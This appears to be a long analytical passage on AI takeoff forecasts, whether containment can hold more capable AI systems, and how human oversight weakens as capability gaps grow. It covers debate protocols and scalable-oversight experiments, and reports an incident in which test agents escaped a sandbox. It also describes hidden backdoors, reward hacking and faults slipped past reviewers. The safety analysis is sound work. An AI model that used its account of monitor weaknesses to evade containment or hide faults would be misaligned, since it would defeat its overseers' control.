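Davidson and Houlden begin with AI that can do everything the human researchers at an AI company do, in large numbers and at high speed. Their median guess is that this alone makes software progress 8 times faster. They estimate that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its effective limit.

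Davidson and Houlden get this figure in two steps, using human learning as a reference point. A person's brain does perhaps 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime. If training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, that training is ten thousand times, or 4 orders of magnitude, less efficient than human learning. Both numbers are very uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

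The second step is to ask how much better than human learning any learning could be. They multiply seven guesses:

| Improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network the size of a brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
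| Combining the best of the differences between people | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest guess comes from a rule of thumb that a language model should be trained on about 20 pieces of data per adjustable parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years, at one per second, so by this standard it is badly undertrained. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the rule might not apply to brains.

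Multiplied together, the guesses give 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice. Adding the 2 to 6 orders from the first step gives a total of 6 to 16. The effective computing power behind AI, which combines more hardware with better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat the total as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

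They then ran many simulations with different values for the initial speed-up, the returns and the limit. In about 60% of them, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to ChatGPT. These forecasts fall between those of Bostrom, who found a transition of days or weeks plausible, and those of the economists and AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

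### How much the limit affects the forecast

A critic objected that the forecast offers almost no support for its figures for the limit. It assumes that a better learning algorithm could be at most 30 times as good as the brain's, but the critic argued that known physics would hardly rule out 3 million times. The critic also argued that the simulations and formulas make a guess look like a finding, so casual readers will overestimate the evidence behind it.

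Davidson largely accepted the point about the learning algorithm. He said the entry stood for all the improvements nobody had thought of and was especially poorly grounded. But he said the paper did have some evidence about the limit. The gap between AI training and human learning can be measured at least roughly, and ten orders of magnitude is a much bigger efficiency gain than machine learning has ever achieved. He also thought a precise model of uncertain guesses was more useful than vague guesses, since other people could change the inputs.

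The critic is right that the evidence is weak, but this affects some results far more than others. When another reader questioned the cut from 14 to 10, Davidson reran the simulation with the top raised to 16 orders of magnitude above human learning. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, because the explosion gets that far while still well below any of the limits. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points. So the forecast of an overwhelming acceleration depends much more on a very high ceiling than the forecast of a sharp one does.

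A low limit would matter much more, because in Davidson and Houlden's model each doubling of software lowers the returns, ρ, by the same amount until they reach zero at the limit. ρ has therefore halved by the halfway point. If it starts at their median of 1.2, it falls below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows down from then on. In the logistic equation, by contrast, AI that has covered half the orders of magnitude to a ceiling 6 orders away has slowed by only 0.1%.

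The limit also affected their estimate of where ρ starts. They began with computer vision data, in which software efficiency had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raised this to about 4 because better training and fine-tuning also make AI more capable, then cut it to 1.7 because an explosion on fixed hardware would have less computing power for experiments and no new scales of hardware to exploit. Finally, they assumed that ρ falls steadily as progress approaches a limit ten orders of magnitude away, and that ordinary progress would use up about three of those by 2030, which reduced the estimate to 1.2. If the limit were only six orders away, the same calculation would give about 0.85, and progress would start to slow as soon as the initial speed-up was over.

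Nobody knows whether returns fade gradually like this. Davidson and Houlden say returns could worsen much sooner, perhaps because further progress needs enormous experiments, or stay about the same until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. The speed of takeoff may therefore depend as much on how gradually the ceiling takes effect as on how high it is.

### How strong the loop is now

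The case for ρ being above 1 goes back to Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every six months, and argued that efficiency was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. If so, the feedback from better AI researchers could more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

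Eth and Davidson also considered the obstacles of a fixed supply of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system. They reply that better algorithms let experiments and training runs use less computing power, so companies could use some of the gains to shorten them. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation in this way, the results barely changed. Ord objects that training can't keep getting shorter indefinitely, though a minimum of a few days would still allow a great deal of progress.

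Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the whole loop with recent data. They ask whether better AI is enough to make AI progress accelerate if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{return to research}\times\text{effect of capability on research}\times\text{effect of algorithms on capability}>1$$

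They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5. So progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

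The best available estimate is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that research as a whole tends to speed up less than the human tasks within it, because research needs more than labour.

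But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would average about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, and some evidence supports this. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in research, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Neither figure measures how much faster research went overall.

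Even a good measurement wouldn't settle whether an explosion was under way. Ord shows that a singularity depends on how growth responds to capability all the way up, so returns over any finite range can neither confirm one nor rule it out. For example, if capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but capability would never reach infinity, even though the first months would look like the start of a singularity. Measurements are also noisy, and near the tipping point a small error in r could change the predicted outcome from a fizzle to an explosion, or the reverse. Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests also watching whether returns are rising and how far generation times could fall.

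### Ceilings inside the loop

Some AI research tasks have far less room for improvement than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips. If a kernel already achieves half of the chip's maximum performance, AI can at most double its efficiency. Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of the classes of algorithms had barely become more efficient over several decades, while about a quarter took less than a year on average to double in efficiency.

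Such local ceilings could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training an AI system takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still take half as much computing power as before. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can easily check whether a change worked, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

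The loop can also speed up without AI getting much smarter. If capability has a hard ceiling but efficiency doesn't, AI research could keep accelerating while producing ever cheaper copies of a system at the same level. Karnofsky's huge population of human-level AI systems could then arrive quickly even if superintelligence never did. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI could improve quickly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but slowly at messier work. In that case, a fast takeoff in AI research would be weak evidence of a fast takeoff in strategy or persuasion.

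### Preparing before the loop closes

Eth and Davidson recommend that companies put strong technical safeguards in place before automating AI research, and watch for early signs of acceleration. They warn that rules based on computing power would quickly go out of date in a software explosion, which is why Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty also bans some research. Eth and Davidson also recommend that governments track companies' research progress and test the most powerful systems they use internally, because those systems might be several generations ahead of anything on sale.

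Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. He also lists possible restrictions, including a limit on how much capability may increase each month and compulsory pauses at set levels. A pause helps however high the ceiling is, but it has to apply at a capability level below the fast part of the curve. In the example where each doubling is faster than the last, AI that has improved tenfold in 2.6 months needs only another 2.3 months to improve a further hundred-thousandfold.

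## Whether a more capable system can be contained

If AI development paused, people would still have to control the systems companies have already built. One way is containment, which means restricting what a system can reach and do, whatever its aims. If containment works, even a badly misaligned system can do little harm. Whether it works depends on how much room more capable systems have to get better at escaping.

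The case against relying on containment is that keepers have to block every way out but can block only those that somebody has thought of. A system about as clever as its keepers will mostly think of the same ones, but a far cleverer system may find others. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal cites a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes AI safety videos. Miles likens people fighting such a system to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster, and sees no point in going into the details because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent.

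But some contests are so unequal that skill doesn't help the disadvantaged side. Computers have checked every chess position with a king and queen against a lone king, and the side with the queen can force a win from almost all of them. The best player in the world, with the lone king, loses that ending to any competent club player.

Keepers can also prove that some barriers are sound. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, among other methods, formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. If keepers prove that a program can never pass on more than one word a day, no amount of intelligence will get two words through it. Containment still depends on the chip working as designed, on one word a day being harmless, and on no employee switching the program off. A system could still escape through one of these assumptions in a way nobody imagined, but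 keepers are better off defending a short list of assumptions than a whole computer network.

### Chess at odds

Chess players have long had a way to find out how large an advantage makes up for a given lack of skill. In a game at odds, the stronger player starts with a piece missing. titotal, whose rating is about 1100, tried this against the chess engine Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549. On the Elo scale that chess uses, a player facing an opponent rated D points higher should score on average

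$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 2,449 points, that is less than one point in a million games.

titotal, an amateur, lost only one game in ten when Stockfish played without its queen. titotal tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides had exchanged their bishops and knights, the lead was 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with. The two sides were about even when Stockfish played without its two bishops. When it was missing only a rook, titotal took about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

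An amateur chess player with an extra queen can beat a much stronger opponent. titotal concludes that there will always be some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome, and that a less intelligent AI working with people might defeat a much more intelligent one working against them.

However, the experiment made being a queen ahead look safer than it is. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will find the best replies, which makes it poor at tricking an amateur. Several people have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with pieces missing. In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, a person has to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against the version that starts without a queen.

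The best documented slow games took place in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which the engine started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166, including two International Masters. The players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. The engine ran on one home computer and moved at blitz speed, playing up to 12 games at once. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

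Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) report results against grandmasters. Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports two more matches, against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players.

| Engine's handicap | Opponent | Time for each player | Points, engine to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
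| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | Jerusalem field | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead at the last of these handicaps, and several other grandmasters tried.

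How much an advantage helps depends on the skill of whoever has it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. In Jerusalem, everyone who won at rook odds had an accuracy score of at least 97%, measured against Stockfish's choices, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92%. So people who control a more capable system's electricity, computers and doors still need the skill to use that control, and they may have to use it almost without error.

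Time to think also matters a great deal. The engine scored about as well in slow games against the Jerusalem players as in blitz against grandmasters rated some 550 points higher. According to Leela Chess Zero, humans play about 600 points better in slow games than in blitz. Keepers get some of the same benefit if they can make a system wait while they think, as with the authorisation delays in Luuk's model.

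Handicaps that had protected human players also stopped being enough as engines improved. The best earlier result at knight odds in slower games against grandmasters was Komodo Dragon's, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. That result would have suggested that a knight was enough to protect a grandmaster. Playing better chess in general was only part of the improvement. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that examining more positions per move improved Leela's play at odds only up to a point, after which it began to play like the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at odds. A new search method that avoided this gained about 150 points against people. Overcoming a handicap is partly a separate skill, so a test of general ability could underestimate how well a system would do against the people trying to contain it.

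### What chess leaves out

These results refute the idea that the more intelligent side must win. They don't show how large an advantage people would need over a superintelligence, because chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. titotal lists secret information, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies as features of the real world that favour the cleverer side. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay, *when do brains beat brawn in chess*, notes that chess has no real equivalent of overturning the board or coercing the judges. But people's advantage could also be far greater than a queen, because a system that escapes early would still depend on people for electricity and servers, and could face all the world's armed forces.

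Chess players also know that they are playing, whereas people may not know that an AI system is working against them. One reader objected to titotal that noticing deception is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a hostile system wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. This seems right, and it means that people can lose their advantage without ever using it, which is a reason to impose restrictions before anyone has grounds for suspicion.

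Repeated escape attempts also make containment more likely to fail. titotal's nine wins in ten would be excellent in a match, but a barrier that holds nine times in ten has only a 35% chance of surviving ten independent attempts. A system might not get ten attempts, though, since its keepers could shut it down after catching the first.

### Ordinary security or counter-espionage

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose auditing, monitoring, least privilege and designs that let people reverse a system's actions. They intend these for the more limited AI they expect, and don't claim that the measures would contain a superintelligence. They call the prospect of building a "galaxy brain" and keeping it in a box terrifying.

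Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. Better AI makes deception easier but also helps people detect it, and the people containing a system can examine its internals, which no security service can do with a spy's brain. The value of this depends on how well researchers can interpret what they find. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on several layers of defence, so a system that gets past one still faces the others.

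The AI Futures Project accepts containment measures for systems near human level. It compares superintelligence to Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, borrowing a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that divides attackers into Mossad and everyone else. In the joke, a good password and care with email will stop everyone else, but Mossad will replace your phone with phone-shaped uranium if it wants your data.

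The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary cybersecurity depends on three assumptions. First, defenders know for certain that some of their tools, such as spam filters, aren't working against them. Second, attackers won't spend a state's resources on one victim. Third, the legal order that protects the victim will survive, however long a hacker evades the police. The AI Futures Project thinks a hostile superintelligence would violate all three assumptions, so the better plan is to avoid making an enemy of it, which requires alignment.

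The comparison with Mossad assumes some of what it needs to show. Mossad is dangerous because it has staff, money, equipment and a government behind it, as well as clever people. A sealed AI system starts with none of these and is closer to one brilliant spy in a cell. It would have to get out or recruit help before it had anything like a state's resources. The point about knowing who is on your side is much stronger. A company that uses AI to write its security software and monitor its other AI systems can't be sure that none of the AI it relies on for security is working against it.

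Intelligence services vet their staff for loyalty and also tell each person only what the job requires, in case the vetting has failed. The AI Futures Project likewise calls control an important part of an overall safety plan.

### Weak containment below superintelligence

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test reached real systems outside the test. OpenAI examines the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The immediate consequences were limited, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), though many people called the incident a warning shot.

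In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology), Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI safety researchers have mostly seen the incident as a failure of alignment, while security practitioners have seen a company that neglected basic precautions, and no new milestone in what AI can do. Kapoor and Narayanan think both groups have a point, but they say that known control methods would have prevented the incident. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, rejects the lesson that AI "went rogue" and blames self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

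If so, it shows that containment can fail well below superintelligence when the barriers are weak. It doesn't show how high the ceiling is, or whether the best available barriers would hold a much more capable system. But it should worry people on both sides of the debate. A low ceiling doesn't protect anyone if companies don't use the methods that work below it, and a company that neglects known precautions is unlikely to build the stronger ones that a high ceiling would require.

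Kapoor and Narayanan now say that controlling AI agents isn't a solved problem. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest in better methods, turn existing research into usable tools, and change organisations so that people use those tools.

### The cost of a tight seal

Operators can make almost any system safe if they restrict it enough. Suppose a system can only submit mathematical proofs, and a small program checks each one and reports only whether it is valid. Very little could go wrong, but mathematicians couldn't read the proofs without giving the system a way to influence them. A system that designs drugs needs someone to make and test what it proposes, and one that runs a laboratory overnight needs control of the equipment. Each relaxed restriction makes the system more useful by giving it another way to affect the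 world.

The more capable a system is, the more its owner gains by loosening its containment. Little is lost by containing a system that is only as useful as a mediocre chemist, but if a system could cure a disease, people who could have been saved die every month it stays contained. If the ceiling on intelligence is high, the pressure to loosen containment therefore grows along with the danger of doing so.

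Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pressure at lower levels of capability. If a person has to approve every action, they expect that person to start approving without checking, or the system to lose out to a less safe competitor. They call handing over larger tasks from start to finish an "ever-present temptation", but they expect market forces to discourage it because poorly controlled AI is too error-prone to make business sense.

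That works best when mistakes show up before a product goes on sale. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees told executives the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. By the employees' account, the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no further security measures.

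Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, and they want the companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would make loose containment more expensive. Liability can discourage harms that a company could afford to pay for, but it is less useful against the largest harms. Narayanan and Kapoor recognised this in their original essay, where they wrote that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation if the company also destroyed civilisation.

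## What human oversight is worth at different capability gaps

Containment limits what an AI system can reach, but people still have to decide whether to accept the work it does within those limits. Oversight is the process by which people, or tools they trust, judge and correct that work. The capability gap, the difference in ability between the system and whoever checks it, makes some parts of oversight much harder than others.

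### Four tasks of oversight

Spotting an error in finished work can take much less skill than doing the work. An accountant can find a wrong total in the books of a company she couldn't run. A human reviewer's chances of catching an AI system's errors fall as the system gets better at avoiding or hiding them, but how quickly depends on the kind of work.

Judging a plan is harder because its results don't exist yet. An overseer who can't follow the reasoning behind a plan has to trust the system's forecast or wait to see how the plan turns out. If the ceiling on forecasting is as low as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, even a very capable system can't predict much further ahead than the person approving its plan.

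Setting aims depends less on the overseer's ability than other parts of oversight do. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still decide whether she would rather be free of pain or keep the full use of her hand, and the surgeon's skill doesn't make him better at deciding this. But she learns her options from the surgeon, who could steer her choice by describing them selectively.

Stopping a system takes almost no skill if the off switch works, and whether it works depends on how well people have restricted the system's access. Knowing when to stop it is harder, because an overseer who can't tell good work from bad will stop the system either too late or so often that it's useless.

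### How much an approval proves

The Elo formula from chess gives a rough idea of how quickly a reviewer's chances of finding a fault decline as the system's lead in ability grows. Suppose that finding a fault is a contest, which a reviewer wins half the time against a system of equal ability. The share of faults that a weaker reviewer finds is then the score the formula predicts for a chess player who is outrated by the same amount. Suppose also that one in ten of the system's proposals has a serious fault, and that the reviewer approves every sound one.

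| Gap in rating | Share of faults the reviewer finds | Chance that an approved proposal is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 36% | 6.6% |
| 400 | 9% | 9.2% |
| 800 | 1% | 9.9% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 9.99% |

Approval by a slightly weaker reviewer still removes about a third of the risk. At a gap of 400 points it removes less than a tenth, and at 1,200 points it removes almost none.

A ceiling on AI capability would limit the gap between a system and its reviewers. If no system could get more than 400 points ahead, reviewers would still find about one fault in eleven even at that gap, and a system that tried to slip 30 faults past them would have a 94% chance of being caught at least once, if they found each fault independently. Without a ceiling, the gap could keep growing, and every further 400 points would cut the reviewers' chance of finding a fault roughly tenfold, towards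 zero.

These figures are for a system that is trying to hide its faults, and honest mistakes may be easier to find. Reviewing may also be easier than hiding a fault. If that gave the reviewer an 800-point head start, a gap of 1,200 points would be no worse than a gap of 400 in an even contest. And if skill at hiding faults has a low ceiling, as skill at noughts and crosses does, the reviewer could keep a fair chance even against a system whose general ability had no limit.

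### Overseers against stronger AI systems

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how skill at oversight changes with general ability. Language models played games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent, and each model received one Elo rating as overseer and another as opponent. The measure of general ability was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

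They expected skill at any game to have two plateaus. Below some level of general ability a model can't really play, and above some higher level it plays perfectly, so more ability helps only between those levels. A simple counting game showed this pattern. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because 21 will be within reach on their next turn whatever the opponent adds. Once models had worked out this strategy, more intelligence didn't help them.

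Engels and colleagues then used four games closer to real oversight to estimate how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points higher in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
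| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimate, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. All four estimates are also extrapolations, since the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart.

How much overseers and opponents improved with general capability may be more informative. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Mafia, both roles improved, but overseers improved faster. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, because opponents gained more from general capability than overseers did. But this was mostly because more capable models wrote more flaws that worked. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working flaw when a stronger model had written it. This is some evidence that the ability to hide flaws plateaus, though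 only among models from early 2025 or before, which were instructed to play a role and used simpler flaws than a real attacker would.

Overseers could also work in a chain. People would use a system they trust to check one slightly more capable, then use that one to check the next. Every check has to succeed, which makes a chain worse than a single check in a contest where equally rated sides each win half the time. An overseer 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed less than 6% of the time.

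Chains work much better in contests that favour the overseer. Suppose the overseer has a head start of 800 points and the final system is 1,200 points more capable. In the model used by Engels and colleagues, if both sides gain equally from ability, a single check succeeds 9% of the time. With three steps of 400 points, each check succeeds 91% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 75% of the time. Seven steps raise the chain's success rate to about 83%, and adding more lowers it. So a chain can extend oversight to much more capable systems, but only if checking is easier than deceiving when the two sides are equally capable.

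Engels and colleagues add that people may have to repeat the process with each new system. If oversight had a 10% chance of failing irrecoverably every month, people would have an even chance of losing control within seven months.

### A proof that people can trust without understanding

Mathematics has the clearest examples of work that is hard to produce but easy to check. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an AI-generated solution to a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. According to OpenAI, as reported in Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, around 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found a proof after 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a computer language for formal proofs, and verifying it took another 17 hours.

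Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This requires no insight into fluids, and it works no matter how much more intelligent the proof's writer is than the person running the check. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they wanted proved, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem.

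Such a check can give people good reason to accept a result they don't understand. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages.

Even in mathematics, checking often lags behind the production of results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an AI model in October 2026. A day later it withdrew three after someone found a sign error, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had formal versions. A formal check also can't show that a result is new or important. Business strategies and foreign policies have no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, so overseers of such work need another way to make checking easier.

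### What debate promises a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers while a person decides who wins. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 1,048,576 (2²⁰), and Bob thinks she is wrong. She has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and she has to split it again. After 20 rounds they are disagreeing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

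In general, let H be a judge who can settle only simple questions. A debate can answer a question q that has the form

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\;H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)$$

This means Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further answer, and so on until the judge, H, agrees with her. With no statements, H can answer only what it could work out alone. With one statement, H can also answer questions whose answers it can check, a class computer scientists call NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can answer questions in PSPACE, a class that is probably far larger and includes perfect play in many board games.

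The judge may need to read remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove that if a logic circuit with s elementary operations can answer a yes-or-no question, a judge needs to look at no more than

$$\log_2 s+3$$

binary digits of the debate. For about a billion operations, that is 33. One debater writes out the result of every operation, the other points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that one.

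These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, that they oppose each other instead of colluding, and that the judge gets the last small question right. Irving and colleagues' hopes for real debates with human judges depend on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they call an empirical question.

When debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can break an easy question into parts so hard that an honest opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, gave a method by which an honest debater can win without enormous computing power. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which loses much of debate's efficiency.

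*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, in which one system, the prover, breaks its claim into parts and another, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The estimator doesn't have to find the mistake. To win, the prover has to show that one of the estimator's probabilities is too high or too low. If neither system can locate the flaw, the prover can't do this reliably, and the estimator wins.

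A paper on prover-estimator debate proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort. An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the conclusion. The method therefore rejects some correct but unstable arguments. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed.

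Debate in effect replaces the capability gap between a person and an AI system with the gap between two AI systems. In theory, the AI systems could surpass the person by any amount, as long as they stayed close to each other in capability and the person could still judge the last simple claim. People who think intelligence has a high ceiling therefore have the most reason to want the theory to hold in practice.

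### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The experiments with people produced 507 judgments in total.

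Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one AI adviser argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This supports the idea that people need an opponent to expose a persuasive adviser's mistakes. But accuracy after debate was only modestly better than guessing, which would have been right half the time, and the experimenters had arranged for about half the participants to start with the wrong general belief. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3%.

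Results with debate were mixed for AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when criticism helps a weaker AI system judge a stronger one's answers. One system proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and the weaker one judged it. Criticism helped in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

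The size of the gap in problem-solving ability didn't determine whether oversight succeeded. In one successful pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while the judge could solve only 12.5%. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and programs and logic puzzles are easier to check than most work.

Oversight is harder during training, because a system that learns from a judge's approval can learn to win approval without doing better work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems under a weaker AI judge. The judge became less and less reliable and the model's accuracy soon fell, but adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers replaced the judge with the correct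 answers. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, so the capability gap was modest. The researchers also had to limit the length of the critic's comments, because otherwise the critic learned to win almost every time.

Weak judges tend to fail by approving too much. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60 to 65% of the best small AI judges' mistakes were approvals of wrong answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) likewise found that AI judges miss faults in solutions to problems they couldn't solve themselves.

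Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models repeated 82 of 83 confident errors by another AI judge. If a thousand reviewers share a blind spot, they are little better than one, and the 94% chance of catching a system that tries 30 times could be far too optimistic.

### Speed, volume and misplaced trust

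Oversight can fail even if the reviewer is as capable as the system, because the system can produce more work than the reviewer has time to check. The heaviest users of OpenAI's coding agent get 60 hours of work from it each day. Someone who spent a full eight-hour day checking that work would have eight minutes for each hour of it.

Reviewers can check a random sample of a system's outputs, which works well against common faults. If 5% of the outputs share a fault, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one faulty output. But if a single output among 1,000 would cause a disaster, a sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including it. Sampling therefore protects least against a system that behaves well until one occasion that matters.

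Reviewers may also stop checking carefully, because a long run of correct answers gives them little reason to read the next one closely. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that trust in AI grows over time and scrutiny falls, while commercial pressure favours weaker oversight.

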